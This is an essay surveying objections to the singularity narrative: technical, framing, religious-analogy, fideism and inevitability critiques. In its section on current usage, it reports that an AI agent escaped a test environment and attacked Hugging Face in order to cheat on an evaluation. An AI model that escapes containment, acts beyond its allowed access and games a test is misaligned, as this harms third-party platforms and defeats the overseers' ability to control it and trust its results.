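# Objections to the technological singularity that do not rest on forecasts

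## What the singularity narrative says and how objections to it differ

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which self-improving machines transform human life beyond recognition. People who expect it reason that such machines would soon become superintelligent, far exceeding the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and that human affairs would then change suddenly and completely. The term "singularity narrative" covers both hopeful versions of this story and versions told as a warning.

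Only some critics of the singularity narrative argue about dates or engineering. Others call it a secular religion, or object that its proponents present choices as inevitable, misdescribe minds, promise a future not worth wanting, or profit from promoting it. A few find it ugly. Whether an objection succeeds depends a good deal on which version of the narrative the critic means.

### Where the idea comes from

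In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, usually because its value grows toward infinity. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) explains that in the technological singularity, the function is the rate of progress. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam put the word into print in this sense in 1958, in a memorial article on his friend John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing. Ulam recalled that they had discussed the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching some essential singularity in human history, beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. The remark was about the pace of change in general and did not involve thinking machines.

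Alan Turing ended a 1951 lecture, quoted in Current Affairs' *The Singularity Prophets* (2020), by predicting that machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" once they began to think. The British mathematician Irving John Good turned that expectation into an argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), an essay that most writers date to 1965. He began with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, then reasoned roughly as follows.

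1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than its human builders could, and therefore better ones than itself.
4. Its successors could do the same, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.
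5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention that people need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to control it.

A book extract that Gizmodo published calls Good's argument a "simple and elegant proof", and ends the quotation just before the proviso about docility. The argument comes close to a proof only as far as the third step. The fourth also assumes that improvements do not shrink or become harder to find too quickly, and researchers use growth models of self-improvement largely to test that assumption. Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, but the argument contains no date, so the failed forecast does not refute it. Its mechanism, in which a system's improvements raise its ability to make further ones, is now called recursive self-improvement. The podcaster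 Dwarkesh Patel still relies on it, and in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) he defended his expectation of superintelligence by 2030.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, applied Ulam's word to Good's mechanism. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center, he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He thought this intelligence could come from computers, from biological improvements to the human brain, or from interfaces so intimate that their users would count as superhuman. He called superhumanity "the essence of the Singularity" and wrote that without it, people would get a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed.

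Vinge added a claim about knowledge, that no current model of reality is good enough to predict what happens after the event. He thought the best analogy was evolution. Animals can adapt and invent, he observed, but often no faster than natural selection works, whereas humans can model the world in their heads and test possibilities there. Greater-than-human minds would bring another jump in speed. He also thought the event was inevitable, given human competitiveness and what technology makes possible. But he immediately qualified this by writing that "we are the initiators" and have some freedom to set the conditions under which it starts.

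The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He argues from what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which says that information technology improves exponentially because each generation of tools helps people build the next, while human intuition expects change to continue in a straight line. According to the Alignment Forum's summary of this view, the last 200 years saw more technological revolutions than the 20,000 before them. Kurzweil extends such curves to predict that AI will reach human level around 2029. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes his prediction that by 2045 people will multiply their effective intelligence "a billion fold by merging with the intelligence we have created". An exponential curve has no mathematical singularity, since its value is finite at every date, so Kurzweil's 2045 is an estimate of when growth becomes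 steep enough to look like a break.

### Three schools that contradict each other

Yudkowsky (2007), an AI theorist who counts himself among Good's successors, sorted these ideas into three schools. Each has a modest core claim, and the three support one another: change speeds up further change, smarter minds would make the future very strange, and intelligence that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. The schools' stronger claims do not support one another in the same way.

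| School | Advocates | Strong claim | An objection that applies to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Kurzweil | Technology follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date its arrivals fairly precisely | The curves are flattening |
| Event horizon | Vinge | Nobody can predict anything about the world after smarter-than-human minds appear | An amateur cannot name a chess computer's next move but can predict that it will win |
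| Intelligence explosion | Good, Yudkowsky | Each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size | Improvements get harder to find |

Yudkowsky points out that anyone who extends today's curves beyond the arrival of smarter-than-human AI contradicts both of the other schools. Kurzweil's dates of 2029 and 2045 show the problem. If machines match humans in 2029 and Good's loop then starts, there is no reason to expect progress to follow the old curve for another sixteen years. If Vinge is right, nobody can say what 2045 will be like.

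A critic who treats the three as one doctrine can therefore refute less than he thinks. Markoff (2016), a technology reporter, wrote that the Singularity is "predicated on Moore's Law", the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and that this doubling seemed close to stalling. This is a serious objection to Kurzweil, and it also applies to Vinge's thirty-year forecast, which he based largely on the trend in hardware. It does not affect Good's argument, which mentions no hardware trend and would work equally well if machines improved through better designs instead of smaller transistors.

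Yudkowsky also complains about a fourth meaning, "Apocalyptism", in which a reader picks up none of the three theses and concludes that some nerds expect a huge, unspecified event. The phrase "rapture of the nerds" often carries this meaning. His complaint is fair insofar as nobody can refute a thesis without premises and a conclusion. But the same standard applies to believers, many of whom use the word "singularity" loosely.

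### How people use the word now

In June 2025 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in his blog post *The Gentle Singularity* that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, from beyond which no signal returns, so the image suits Vinge's thesis that prediction fails. Altman nevertheless made predictions in the same post. He expected systems that find novel insights in 2026, thought that robots able to work in the physical world might follow in 2027, and said that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes.

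The rest of the essay draws on the other two schools. Altman describes a version of Good's loop that still includes humans. AI tools already help researchers to build better AI, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", while conceding that this differs from a system rewriting its own code unaided. He follows Kurzweil in describing gradual change, writing that "the singularity happens bit by bit, and the merge happens slowly", along one smooth exponential curve that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. This last remark undercuts the announcement, because an exponential curve looks that way from every point on it and so gives no more reason to place the singularity in 2025 than in 1925. The blogger thezvi, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, thanked Altman for publishing his thoughts and then told the same story as a warning, objecting that by default things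 will not be fine.

A year later Altman seemed to go further. In *Sam Altman*, an episode of the podcast Relentless released on 25 July, Morse (2026) interviewed him about founding companies and asked what drives him. Altman answered that this was the most important work he could imagine and that "we are now in the singularity, this is the moment", according to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*. In the same conversation he described AI as advancing along an exponential curve with no single tipping point. So he was describing a period that people are living through, much as he had in 2025, rather than a threshold crossed that summer.

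News reports supplied different thresholds for the singularity. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, took the singularity to mean AI that surpasses humans. Zahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, took it to mean technology that can improve itself. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, had read the earlier essay the same way.

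The timing added to the confusion, because days before the podcast appeared, OpenAI had disclosed that an agent running on two of its models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI, in order to cheat on an evaluation. Commenting on a post about this and other advances, Elon Musk said "We are in the Singularity". The industry analyst Brian Jackson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the incident did not prove this, since the models were pursuing a task that humans had set and OpenAI could still shut them down. A commentator in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* saw no evidence of a runaway cycle beyond human control. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, rejected the comparison behind the claim, arguing that human and machine intelligence do not lie on a single scale, so it makes no sense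 to ask which is more intelligent. These replies are compatible because each denies something different, and Altman's remark is vague enough to be consistent with most of them.

### What each kind of objection concludes

Objections sort most cleanly by their conclusions.

- A technical critique concludes that an intelligence explosion will not happen, or that it will be slow or far off.
- A framing objection concludes that the narrative describes technology, history or minds in the wrong terms.
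- A value objection concludes that people should not want the future on offer.
- A sociological objection concludes that listeners should not trust the tellers, or should worry about what the telling does.
- An aesthetic objection concludes that the story or its future is ugly, cheap, childish or dull, and that this counts against it.

Sorting objections by their premises works less well, because critics use the same premise in different ways. In Mind Matters News' *The Singularity — When We Merge With AI — Won't Happen* (2024), the computer scientist Erik Larson denies that the brain is like a machine and concludes that no merger will take place. His premise sounds like a framing objection, but his conclusion needs technical support. Thelot, in *The AI Apocalypse*, finds that warnings about AI resemble old prophecies of the end of the world, and infers that they are of less concern for policy.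 The resemblance might explain why the warnings grip people, but it is little evidence of how large the danger is.

Sometimes an article's headline makes a forecast, but its complaint is about whether the predicted future is desirable. io9's *Why the Singularity isn't going to happen* opens with an enthusiast who promised that potato chips would induce "sublime ecstasy" after the Singularity. The author scorns this vision with some justification, but a tawdry future could still arrive, so the scorn doesn't support the headline.

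### One sentence and five critics

Consider the sentence "by 2045 we will merge with our machines", which condenses Kurzweil's forecast.

A technical critic disputes the date and the mechanism. A billionfold increase takes about thirty doublings, or sixty years at the two-year pace of Moore's Law. The forecast therefore needs a faster pace or a long head start, and if Markoff is right about transistors, the date slips further. Kurzweil can reply that the doubling times shrink and that new kinds of hardware replace exhausted ones. The two sides then argue about measurements.

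A framing critic objects to the wording of the forecast. "Will" presents the result of a long series of decisions as a settled fact, "we" includes billions of people whom nobody has consulted, and "merge" suggests that a person and a program are the same sort of thing and so can blend. In *The Myth Of AI*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014) attacked both the determinism and the equation of people with algorithms. He blamed them on the richest and most influential subculture in technology, which adds a sociological objection to the framing one. A defender might rewrite the sentence as "by 2045 some people will probably choose implants that greatly extend their thinking." If the forecast is still as impressive, the critic has only corrected its style, but if it now sounds like ordinary speculation about a medical product, much of its force came from the wording.

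A critic who objects on grounds of value can accept the whole forecast. Even if humans merge with machines on schedule and the merger works as Kurzweil hopes, two questions remain that progress in engineering cannot answer: whether a mind expanded a billionfold would still be the person who agreed to the procedure, and whether its life would be better or would only have more in it.

A sociological critic looks at the speaker and the audience. In 2010 Kurzweil put the accuracy of his own predictions at 86 percent, but according to *Machines of Loving Grace*, some independent estimates were much lower, which is a reason to give his word less weight. Current Affairs complains that when the investor Peter Thiel says people think too much about climate change and too little about AI, he means superhuman machines, not the present use of AI to spy on people and manipulate them. This could be a damaging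 criticism of Thiel even if the forecast of superhuman machines were true.

Aesthetic critics find the singularity narrative embarrassing. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) compares many of Altman's statements to "a teenager's first sci-fi novel", and the idea of a billionfold mind invites the same comparison. For the comparison to count against the forecast and not just its prose, it needs a further premise linking bad taste to error or harm.

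Suppose that in 2040 surgeons begin to fit a device that greatly extends human thought. The technical critic and Larson will have been wrong. The value critic's objection will be more urgent, since people will be deciding whether to have the operation. If instead 2045 passes and nobody has merged with a machine, Kurzweil will have been wrong, but Good's argument will be unaffected because it does not involve merging.

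## The objection that it is a religion in secular form

Critics who call the singularity narrative a religion usually run three claims together, and each needs different evidence.

- The narrative resembles religion (analogy). To show this, a critic needs a description of some religion that other scholars would accept, passages that match it, and an honest count of the features that don't.
- The narrative descends from religion (genealogy). Resemblance is not enough here, because two peoples can invent the same thing separately. The critic has to find a line of transmission, or at least a contrast with places where the religion never took hold.
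- The narrative does religion's work for believers (function), by consoling them about death, say, or giving them a purpose. The evidence has to come from how believers live, since their books cannot settle it.

Even if all three are true, an intelligence explosion could still happen. Some philosophers therefore make the stronger objection that people who believe in the singularity have too little evidence and so take it on faith.

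### The rapture of the nerds

Most people know the comparison with religion as a joke. In Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998), a character dismisses uploading, or copying minds into computers, as "the Rapture for nerds". The Rapture is the moment when, as many American evangelicals believe, Christ will lift the faithful into heaven. The phrase became "rapture of the nerds", which Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross used as the title of a comic novel in 2012. In MacLeod's novel, the event has already happened. Posthuman minds live on Jupiter, and the narrator belongs to a force that guards everyone else against them, so the characters can mock the faith without doubting that the event was real.

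Others have made the comparison with varying hostility. The programmer Maciej Cegłowski likened believers to a UFO cult. Doctorow, in *When the Singularity is More Than a Literary Device*, introduced an interview with Kurzweil by admitting that he could not tell whether the belief system was technical or spiritual. In May 2011, on the eve of a Second Coming that the broadcaster Harold Camping had predicted, First Things' *The “Rapture” and the “Singularity” Have Much in Common* listed eight parallels, including that both events come at a set moment, defeat death and give people glorified bodies. It concluded that transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome limits such as ageing and death, are open to the same ridicule when they laugh at Camping's followers. This modest conclusion is probably fair, and it requires no theory of where the singularity narrative came from.

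### Geraci's case

The scholar of religion Robert Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, found three main elements in early Jewish and Christian apocalypses: alienation within the present world, desire for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live there in purified bodies. His sources include the Book of Revelation, Paul's letters and Jewish works such as 4 Ezra and 2 Baruch. In these texts, God will soon defeat the forces of evil, and the outcome is settled in advance. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, list dualism first. In the modern version this means mind against body, and with it machine against biology and software against hardware.

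Geraci's main modern texts are four popular books: *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999) by the roboticist Hans Moravec, and *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* by Kurzweil. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci 2010) gives page references for the matches, including these.

| Apocalyptic trait | Moravec | Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| Alienation in the present body | *Mind Children*, p. 121: the loss of knowledge and function is "the worst aspect of personal death" | *The Singularity Is Near*, pp. 8–9: biological minds will never think as well as machines |
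| A deliverance that is certain and near | *Robot*, pp. 142–43: evolution moves inexorably toward machines that surpass people | *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, pp. 13–30: the law of accelerating returns demands exponential growth |
| New bodies | *Mind Children*, pp. 108–12: people copy their minds into machines | *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, p. 142: in a virtual environment "a virtual body will do just fine" |
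| Resurrection of the dead | *Mind Children*, pp. 122–24: future minds simulate the dead in full detail | Interviews from 2009, in *Rolling Stone*, and the film *Transcendent Man* |
| A new world | *Robot*, p. 163: expanding machines leave "a subtler world, with less action and even more thought" | *The Singularity Is Near*, p. 21: "dumb" matter turns into "exquisitely sublime forms of intelligence" |

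The order of events also matches. In Christian apocalyptic writing, Jesus reigns on Earth for a thousand years before the old world ends and the New Jerusalem appears. In Moravec's account, people first enjoy a "comfortable tribalism", which Geraci compares to the Garden of Eden, and only later move into machines. Kurzweil himself makes the connection to religion, calling the work a "spiritual quest" and writing of the need for a new religion.

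The comparison fits Moravec and Kurzweil well, although the number of matches makes it look stronger than it is. The new body, the new world and the escape from death all follow from the belief that a person can exist as software, so several rows of the table record one idea. Some expected features are missing. In the ancient texts God judges people by their conduct, whereas Moravec and Kurzweil offer immortality to everyone. Geraci also notes exceptions among the writers he studies, such as the engineer Kevin Warwick, who expects people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies.

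Good's argument resembles a religion less than Kurzweil's does, because it contains no uploading, no resurrection and no complaint about the body. Thelot extends Geraci's analysis to the warnings about AI, and calls the superintelligence in them a "quasi-magical entity". But ancient apocalypses consoled their readers with a kingdom that would follow the end of the world, and people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone predict no such kingdom.

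A forecast can closely resemble a religious prophecy and still come true. In 1966 the member states of the World Health Organization resolved to eradicate smallpox in about ten years. A critic could have likened the campaigners to a millenarian sect, since a small, devoted group was working to end an ancient disease everywhere and permanently, near a set date. The campaign succeeded, and the last natural case occurred in 1977.

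The resemblance to religion works better as the start of an argument from track record. Thelot points to a list of dates on which people have expected the apocalypse, all of which have so far passed without one, except those still to come. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because if an apocalypse had killed everyone, nobody would be left to record it. Many of the prophets on such lists also reasoned from scripture or private revelation, so their failures are a poor guide to forecasts based on chip prices or growth models. A list of failed technological forecasts would be more relevant.

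### Whether it descends from Christianity

Geraci also claims that belief in transcendent machines and uploading results from the Judaeo-Christian apocalyptic beliefs that pervade Western culture. Sherbert (2024), in *Transhumanism*, similarly calls the transhumanist movement a survival of Christian ideology that is no longer explicitly religious.

The historian David Noble gives the longest history of the religious hopes placed in technology in *The Religion of Technology* (1997), starting with the ninth-century philosopher John Scotus Eriugena, who taught that the mechanical arts could help people recover the likeness to God that Adam lost in the Fall. Noble follows this hope through the medieval monasteries and Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century abbot who prophesied a coming age of the Spirit, to Francis Bacon, who wanted science to restore Adam's dominion over nature. In later chapters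 he finds the same hope among the makers of nuclear weapons, spacecraft, AI and genetic engineering. The engineers in his chapter on AI want to free the mind from the body, much as earlier Christians hoped to free the soul.

Noble shows convincingly that many Western inventors were devout and described their work in Christian terms, but this does not connect Eriugena with Moravec. A historian also needs someone who passed the idea on, and the best candidate is Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit palaeontologist. Teilhard taught that evolution passes from matter through life to mind, and ends when all minds converge at what he called the Omega Point. The physicist Frank Tipler adopted the Omega Point, keeping the name, and identified it with God. Kurzweil's stages of evolution also run from matter through life and brains to a universe that "wakes up", although he doesn't attribute them to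 Teilhard.

This is good evidence that the cosmic part of the story descends from religious ideas, but there is no similar evidence for Good's argument. Good had worked with Turing at Bletchley Park during the war, and Turing's remark about machines outstripping people is enough to explain where Good's reasoning came from.

Geraci's other evidence is a comparison with Japan. Followers of Shinto find sacred power in manufactured things as well as natural ones, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the buddha-nature. When Japanese factories first installed industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rites for them. Geraci infers that a society's religion affects how its people receive robots, and that the Western story about them is only one option. The first inference seems right, but one country is a small sample, and Japan differs from the United States in much besides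 religion. The Japanese investor Masayoshi Son has predicted the singularity for years, so people can evidently accept the forecast without a Christian upbringing.

Even if the forecast of a singularity could be traced entirely to religious ideas, that would not refute it. Rejecting a claim because of its origin is the genetic fallacy. August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail, but chemists accept the structure because of how benzene behaves.

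A belief's origin does matter when the belief has no other support and the origin would have produced it whether or not it was true. If someone believes in uploading only because he grew up among people who expected a resurrection, learning this should make him less confident. It need not trouble someone who can state the argument for uploading and defend its premises. A shared origin can also weaken testimony, because a thousand believers who absorbed the same hope in childhood provide little more evidence than one.

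### Löwith and Blumenberg on progress

The philosophers Karl Löwith and Hans Blumenberg disagreed about the broader question of whether the modern belief in progress is secularised Christian hope.

In *Meaning in History* (1949), Löwith argued that the modern belief in progress is a religious idea in secular form. On his reading, the Greeks saw human affairs as a cycle of growth and decay, like the seasons, while Jews and Christians saw history as a single story that moves toward a fulfilment. He traced this second view back from Marx and Hegel through Condorcet and Voltaire to Augustine and the Bible. He argued that modern thinkers had kept the shape of the story but dropped the God who guaranteed its ending. This leaves them with no grounds for expecting a fulfilment, since the record of events alone doesn't show that history is heading anywhere.

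Blumenberg argued in reply, in *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1966), that to prove inheritance a historian would have to identify what passed from Christians to moderns and show that it stayed the same. He thought the belief in progress fails this test because in Christian eschatology, the doctrine of the last things, the end breaks into history from outside, while believers in progress expect a future that grows out of what people are already doing. He traced their belief to other sources, including astronomy, where observers had to pool their records over many generations and could see that later astronomers knew more.

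Blumenberg explained the likeness differently, by what he called reoccupation. He argued that Christians had accustomed Europeans to asking what history as a whole is for. When the Christian answer no longer convinced them, Europeans kept asking the question, and they expanded the modest idea of progress until it seemed to answer that too.

By Blumenberg's test, neither Kurzweil nor Vinge is writing eschatology. Kurzweil extends curves from the present, and Vinge has human engineers cause the break in history past which nobody can see. But Kurzweil also claims that the universe will wake up. No trend in chips could support this claim, which amounts to an answer about what everything is for, and reoccupation describes it well.

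If Löwith is right, defenders of the singularity must stop assuming that history has a direction. Kurzweil would have to give up much of his account, because he presents the arrival of superintelligence as the latest stage in a process that began with the first matter. Good's argument would be unaffected, since it does not depend on where history is going. If Blumenberg is right, critics cannot infer that the singularity descends from religious belief just because it resembles it, but they can object that its defenders overreach. Neither conclusion changes how likely it is that a superintelligent machine will be built.

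Both men also assumed a sharper division between faith and progress than existed in English-speaking countries. Joseph Priestley, a clergyman and chemist, and his contemporary Richard Price regarded progress as God's plan at work, so they had nothing to secularise. This blend stayed popular in the United States, where the singularity narrative mostly developed. Löwith's suspicion is therefore more plausible there than in Voltaire's France, though it still needs evidence about particular authors.

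### What believers get from it

A critic can also call the belief religious because of what it does for people, whatever its origins. Geraci takes the term "authentic fake" from the historian of religions David Chidester, who uses it for fraudulent practices that still do authentic religious work, such as giving people a sense of transcendence and a community. Chidester defines religion as negotiating what it means to be human with respect to the superhuman and the subhuman. Transhumanist groups easily meet this definition, but arguably so does a seminar that compares human minds with those of apes and computers. A definition this broad makes it less informative to call transhumanism a religion.

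Geraci describes more specific signs of religion in *The Cult of Kurzweil*, published in Religion Dispatches. Believers have sacred books and follow bodily practices meant to keep them alive until the day of upload, such as Kurzweil's regimen of hundreds of vitamin supplements. Kurzweil also promises to resurrect his father. Geraci calls the movement a genuine religious tradition and says it is "totally unclear" whether its predictions are correct.

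His evidence about the wider field is more mixed. When he surveyed robotics enthusiasts, largely through a hobby website, 30 percent had read at least one book of this kind. Yet at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, many people told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims before. This is hard to reconcile with Lanier's complaint, which Geraci quotes, that Singularity books are as common in computer science departments as images of the Rapture in evangelical bookshops. Geraci also points to Singularity University, which Kurzweil helped to found. Its first graduate programme received more than 1,200 applications for 40 places, though while some applicants may have wanted salvation, others surely wanted to make contacts.

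Greg Epstein, the humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, collected stronger cases for his book *Tech Agnostic*. *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, an article adapted from the book, describes a church called Way of the Future. Anthony Levandowski, a self-driving car engineer, registered it with the American tax authorities to worship a godhead based on AI. He closed it in 2021, gave its remaining $172,000 or so to a civil rights fund, and in 2023 announced a revival with a "couple thousand people".

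Epstein also interviewed Lincoln Cannon, a leading Mormon transhumanist, who told him that the resurrection of the dead and the singularity are "the same thing" in his mind. In *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology*, Cannon (2011) had agreed that the singularity in itself is not a religion, though it is compatible with one. These views are consistent, because a Mormon may expect God to fulfil the promise of resurrection through a machine that an atheist also expects.

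Epstein's largest example, Roko's Basilisk, is his weakest. It is a thought experiment, posted on the forum LessWrong, about a future superintelligence that tortures everyone who heard of it and did not help to build it, a punishment that plainly resembles hell. Yudkowsky, who founded the forum, eventually banned discussion of the idea, saying it had psychologically damaged some readers. Epstein ranks the Basilisk above Way of the Future as a belief community but gives no figure for how many people believed in it, and the readers' distress is poor evidence that such a community existed.

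The anthropologist Beth Singler writes about communities that aim to perfect human rationality and deride religion, yet return to religious tropes. Epstein thinks atheists repeat these patterns because they fear death, and that they crave what Ernest Becker called the "denial of death" as much as the devout do. This explanation fits Kurzweil rather well. Extending it to believers in the singularity generally would require showing that their belief makes them less afraid, but it presumably makes those who expect the singularity to kill them more afraid.

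Survey researchers have measured how common the belief is more than what it does for the people who hold it. The media scholar Michael Latzer surveyed internet users in Switzerland, and 45 percent said they believed in a future superintelligence, according to the Swiss broadcaster SRF. Among regular ChatGPT users, 25 percent expected that people could overtake biological evolution with the technology's help. SRF gives no sample size, dates or question wording, so the figures show at most that the belief reaches well beyond Silicon Valley. Latzer worries that such ideas may stop people from approaching technology rationally. But people can expect superintelligence without revering it, as they might expect fusion power. A survey of the belief's function would ask whether it comforts people or changes how they face death.

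In 2026 a writer for The Free Press reported a running joke in San Francisco that AI researchers are "building God". No one the writer had met meant it literally. The researchers had mostly lapsed from their faith or never had one, and used the word as shorthand for how powerful they expect self-improving systems to become. The writer also rejected the idea that their work was a substitute for religion, arguing that people have always found meaning in intense, world-shaping work.

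The Free Press report depends on one person's acquaintances, and Levandowski is an obvious exception. National Catholic Reporter finds the language of Silicon Valley increasingly religious, though figures of speech do not show what the speakers believe. The Free Press report is believable as an account of most researchers, and it rebuts the claim that they worship a machine. It does not rebut Geraci, who says himself that the authors he studies almost uniformly reject the God of the Bible. The Free Press writer grants that the work gives people meaning but denies that this makes it a faith, which is reasonable, because medicine and politics give people meaning too. Critics therefore have to name something that the singularity offers and an absorbing career does not, and their best candidate is victory over death.

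### Whether belief outruns the evidence

Fideism, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fideism*, is the view that faith is in some sense independent of reason, or even opposed to it. Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011), in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, accuse believers in the singularity of fideism. They expanded the accusation in 2012 with Paul Bello.

1. The claim that the singularity will come within a century or so is weighty, and concerns something that nobody has seen.
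2. People can base belief in such a claim on deductive argument, on direct perception, or on faith.
3. No deductive argument for the singularity succeeds.
4. Nobody has perceived it, and what people do perceive counts against it, since a sharp toddler makes a mockery of any machine that tries to converse.
5. So those who believe in the singularity believe on faith.
6. Faith is not acceptable in science and engineering, so nobody should take the belief seriously.

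The longer version adds that the singularity may still happen. The objection is to the way people believe in it, and their belief could still be true.

The objection wrongly assumes that deduction, perception and faith are the only grounds for belief. Astronomers infer from other stars and well-tested physics that the Sun will swell into a red giant in about five billion years, although they cannot deduce this from axioms alone and nobody has watched it happen to the Sun. Most knowledge about the future is inferred in this way. Vinge made a similar complaint in a published reply, saying that pure rationalism is not much use outside mathematics and that people who plan under uncertainty must consider several scenarios and watch for signs of each.

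Bringsjord and his co-authors can answer that they grade their categories. A moderate rationalist asks only for an "evident" argument, and the 2012 version measures arguments on a scale of strength, on which an argument is only as strong as its weakest step. These standards allow for ordinary inference. But then they have to show that the case for the singularity is weak, and their case against its first premise mainly shows that the premise is uncertain. That premise, which they take from the philosopher David Chalmers, is that human-level AI will eventually exist unless something prevents it. They reply that human minds might compute things that no ordinary computer can. This possibility is coherent, but the transhumanist writer Michael Anissimov objected that he could not see on what basis they asserted it. The mere possibility that the premise is false does not make believing it a matter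 of faith.

A better argument for this objection starts from probability. When several steps are each uncertain, a conclusion that depends on all of them is usually less probable than the least probable step. Someone who gives each of four independent steps a probability of 0.8 should give the four together 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. So a person who finds every stage of Good's loop likely may still not be justified in expecting the explosion. This is a serious problem for anyone who calls the singularity certain, but not for someone who puts the chance at 40 percent and plans accordingly. Her estimates for the steps may be guesses, and critics should question them, but she is not being irrational.

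The comparison with a toddler no longer supports the argument. SRF now describes AI as the first technology that can imitate human language perfectly. That may overstate what AI can do, but it would have sounded absurd in 2011. Bringsjord and Bringsjord offered machines' failure to converse as evidence against the singularity. If it was, then success at conversation must be at least weak evidence for the singularity, which means the belief is open to evidence after all.

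In a 2012 essay, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot criticized a narrower claim, that people will live forever as software. Kurzweil and Moravec hold that a person is a pattern and survives wherever a computer runs a good enough copy of it. But a computer that can run one copy can run two, and two separate copies cannot both be identical to the original without being identical to each other. Proudfoot adds that if a copy is not the original person when a second copy exists, it is not the original person when it is the only copy.

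She found the reasons for the belief inadequate, so she looked for what else sustains it. She drew on Freud and on terror management theory, a psychological account of how people defend themselves against the knowledge that they will die. She also noticed a similarity to Christian mysticism. Kurzweil writes that the Singularity, like the sun, is hard to look at directly, and in the eleventh century Anselm of Canterbury wrote that the light in which God dwells was too bright for the eye of his soul.

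On its own, the psychological explanation would commit the genetic fallacy again. It becomes legitimate only once the argument about copies has succeeded, because it then explains why people hold on to a mistake. Francis Heylighen, a systems theorist who agreed with Proudfoot about the religious parallels, dismissed her distinctions as "analytic nitpicking" of the sort that scientists and practitioners ignore. But they would matter to a patient deciding whether to let a clinic destroy his brain in order to copy it. Proudfoot concedes that she has not falsified the singularity, and she is right, since machines could improve themselves into superintelligence even if nobody can survive as software.

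Defenders' general reply to the charge of faith is that the narrative posits nothing supernatural and can be tested. Self-improving machines, if they come, will be physical objects whose behavior anyone can check. This distinguishes the forecast from belief in an invisible God, although religious prophecies can also be easy to check, as Camping's for May 2011 was.

The strength of this objection depends largely on how believers respond when their claims are tested. Kurzweil's prediction of human-level AI by 2029 can be proved wrong, unlike a prediction that always stays twenty years ahead. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who takes superintelligence very seriously, has observed that forecasts of human-level AI have kept about that distance since the 1940s. Good's argument gives no date, but researchers can test its steps separately, for instance by measuring whether AI systems speed up the design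 of their successors. Bringsjord and his co-authors proposed as a milestone a machine that takes a simple function in mathematical notation and writes the program for it. Vinge asked to hear more, and thought that computers of the day could probably do it.

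## The objection that it presents choices as destiny

In the ancient apocalypses that Geraci studied, God had fixed the outcome in advance. Critics with no interest in religion find a similar certainty in the singularity narrative and object to it on political grounds. Companies decide to train larger models, investors decide to pay for them, and governments decide whether to allow it. A writer who describes the result as the next stage of history leaves out these decisions, and readers may conclude that they have nothing to decide.

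People can have a choice even when others can predict what they will choose. Traffic planners can predict tomorrow's jam, although every driver could stay at home. A defender of the singularity can likewise say that superintelligence is coming because of what people will predictably choose. Vinge argued this way in 1993, saying that automation brought such large commercial and military advantages that a country that banned it would only ensure that someone else got it first. This is a good argument that no single government can stop the process. Vinge also claimed that progress would continue even if every government were in deadly fear of the outcome, but he did not give the evidence about treaties and enforcement that this claim needs.

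The objection works best against people who skip such evidence and appeal to a law of progress instead.

### How long-range forecasts are built

In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) examine where that appeal comes from. They collected no new data. Instead, they reviewed the history of the debate, sorted its participants into two camps and looked for the assumptions that divide them. "Transformationalists" expect AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics" doubt it. Strong transformationalists consider the change certain, while weak ones consider it probable. Weak skeptics expect slower change, and strong skeptics think that nobody can usefully forecast so far ahead.

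The camps disagree about three questions. The first is whether intelligence can exist outside biology, and whether anyone could recognise it there. The second is how much history a forecaster should use, since some go back to the Big Bang. The third is whether innovations will outpace bottlenecks, the problems that hold up further progress. If they do, the result is a singularity. If they only keep pace, growth is steady, and if they fall behind, it stagnates. Fisher and Severini argue that nobody can settle these questions by scientific proof, so knowing how today's models work gives an engineer less authority on them than the public assumes.

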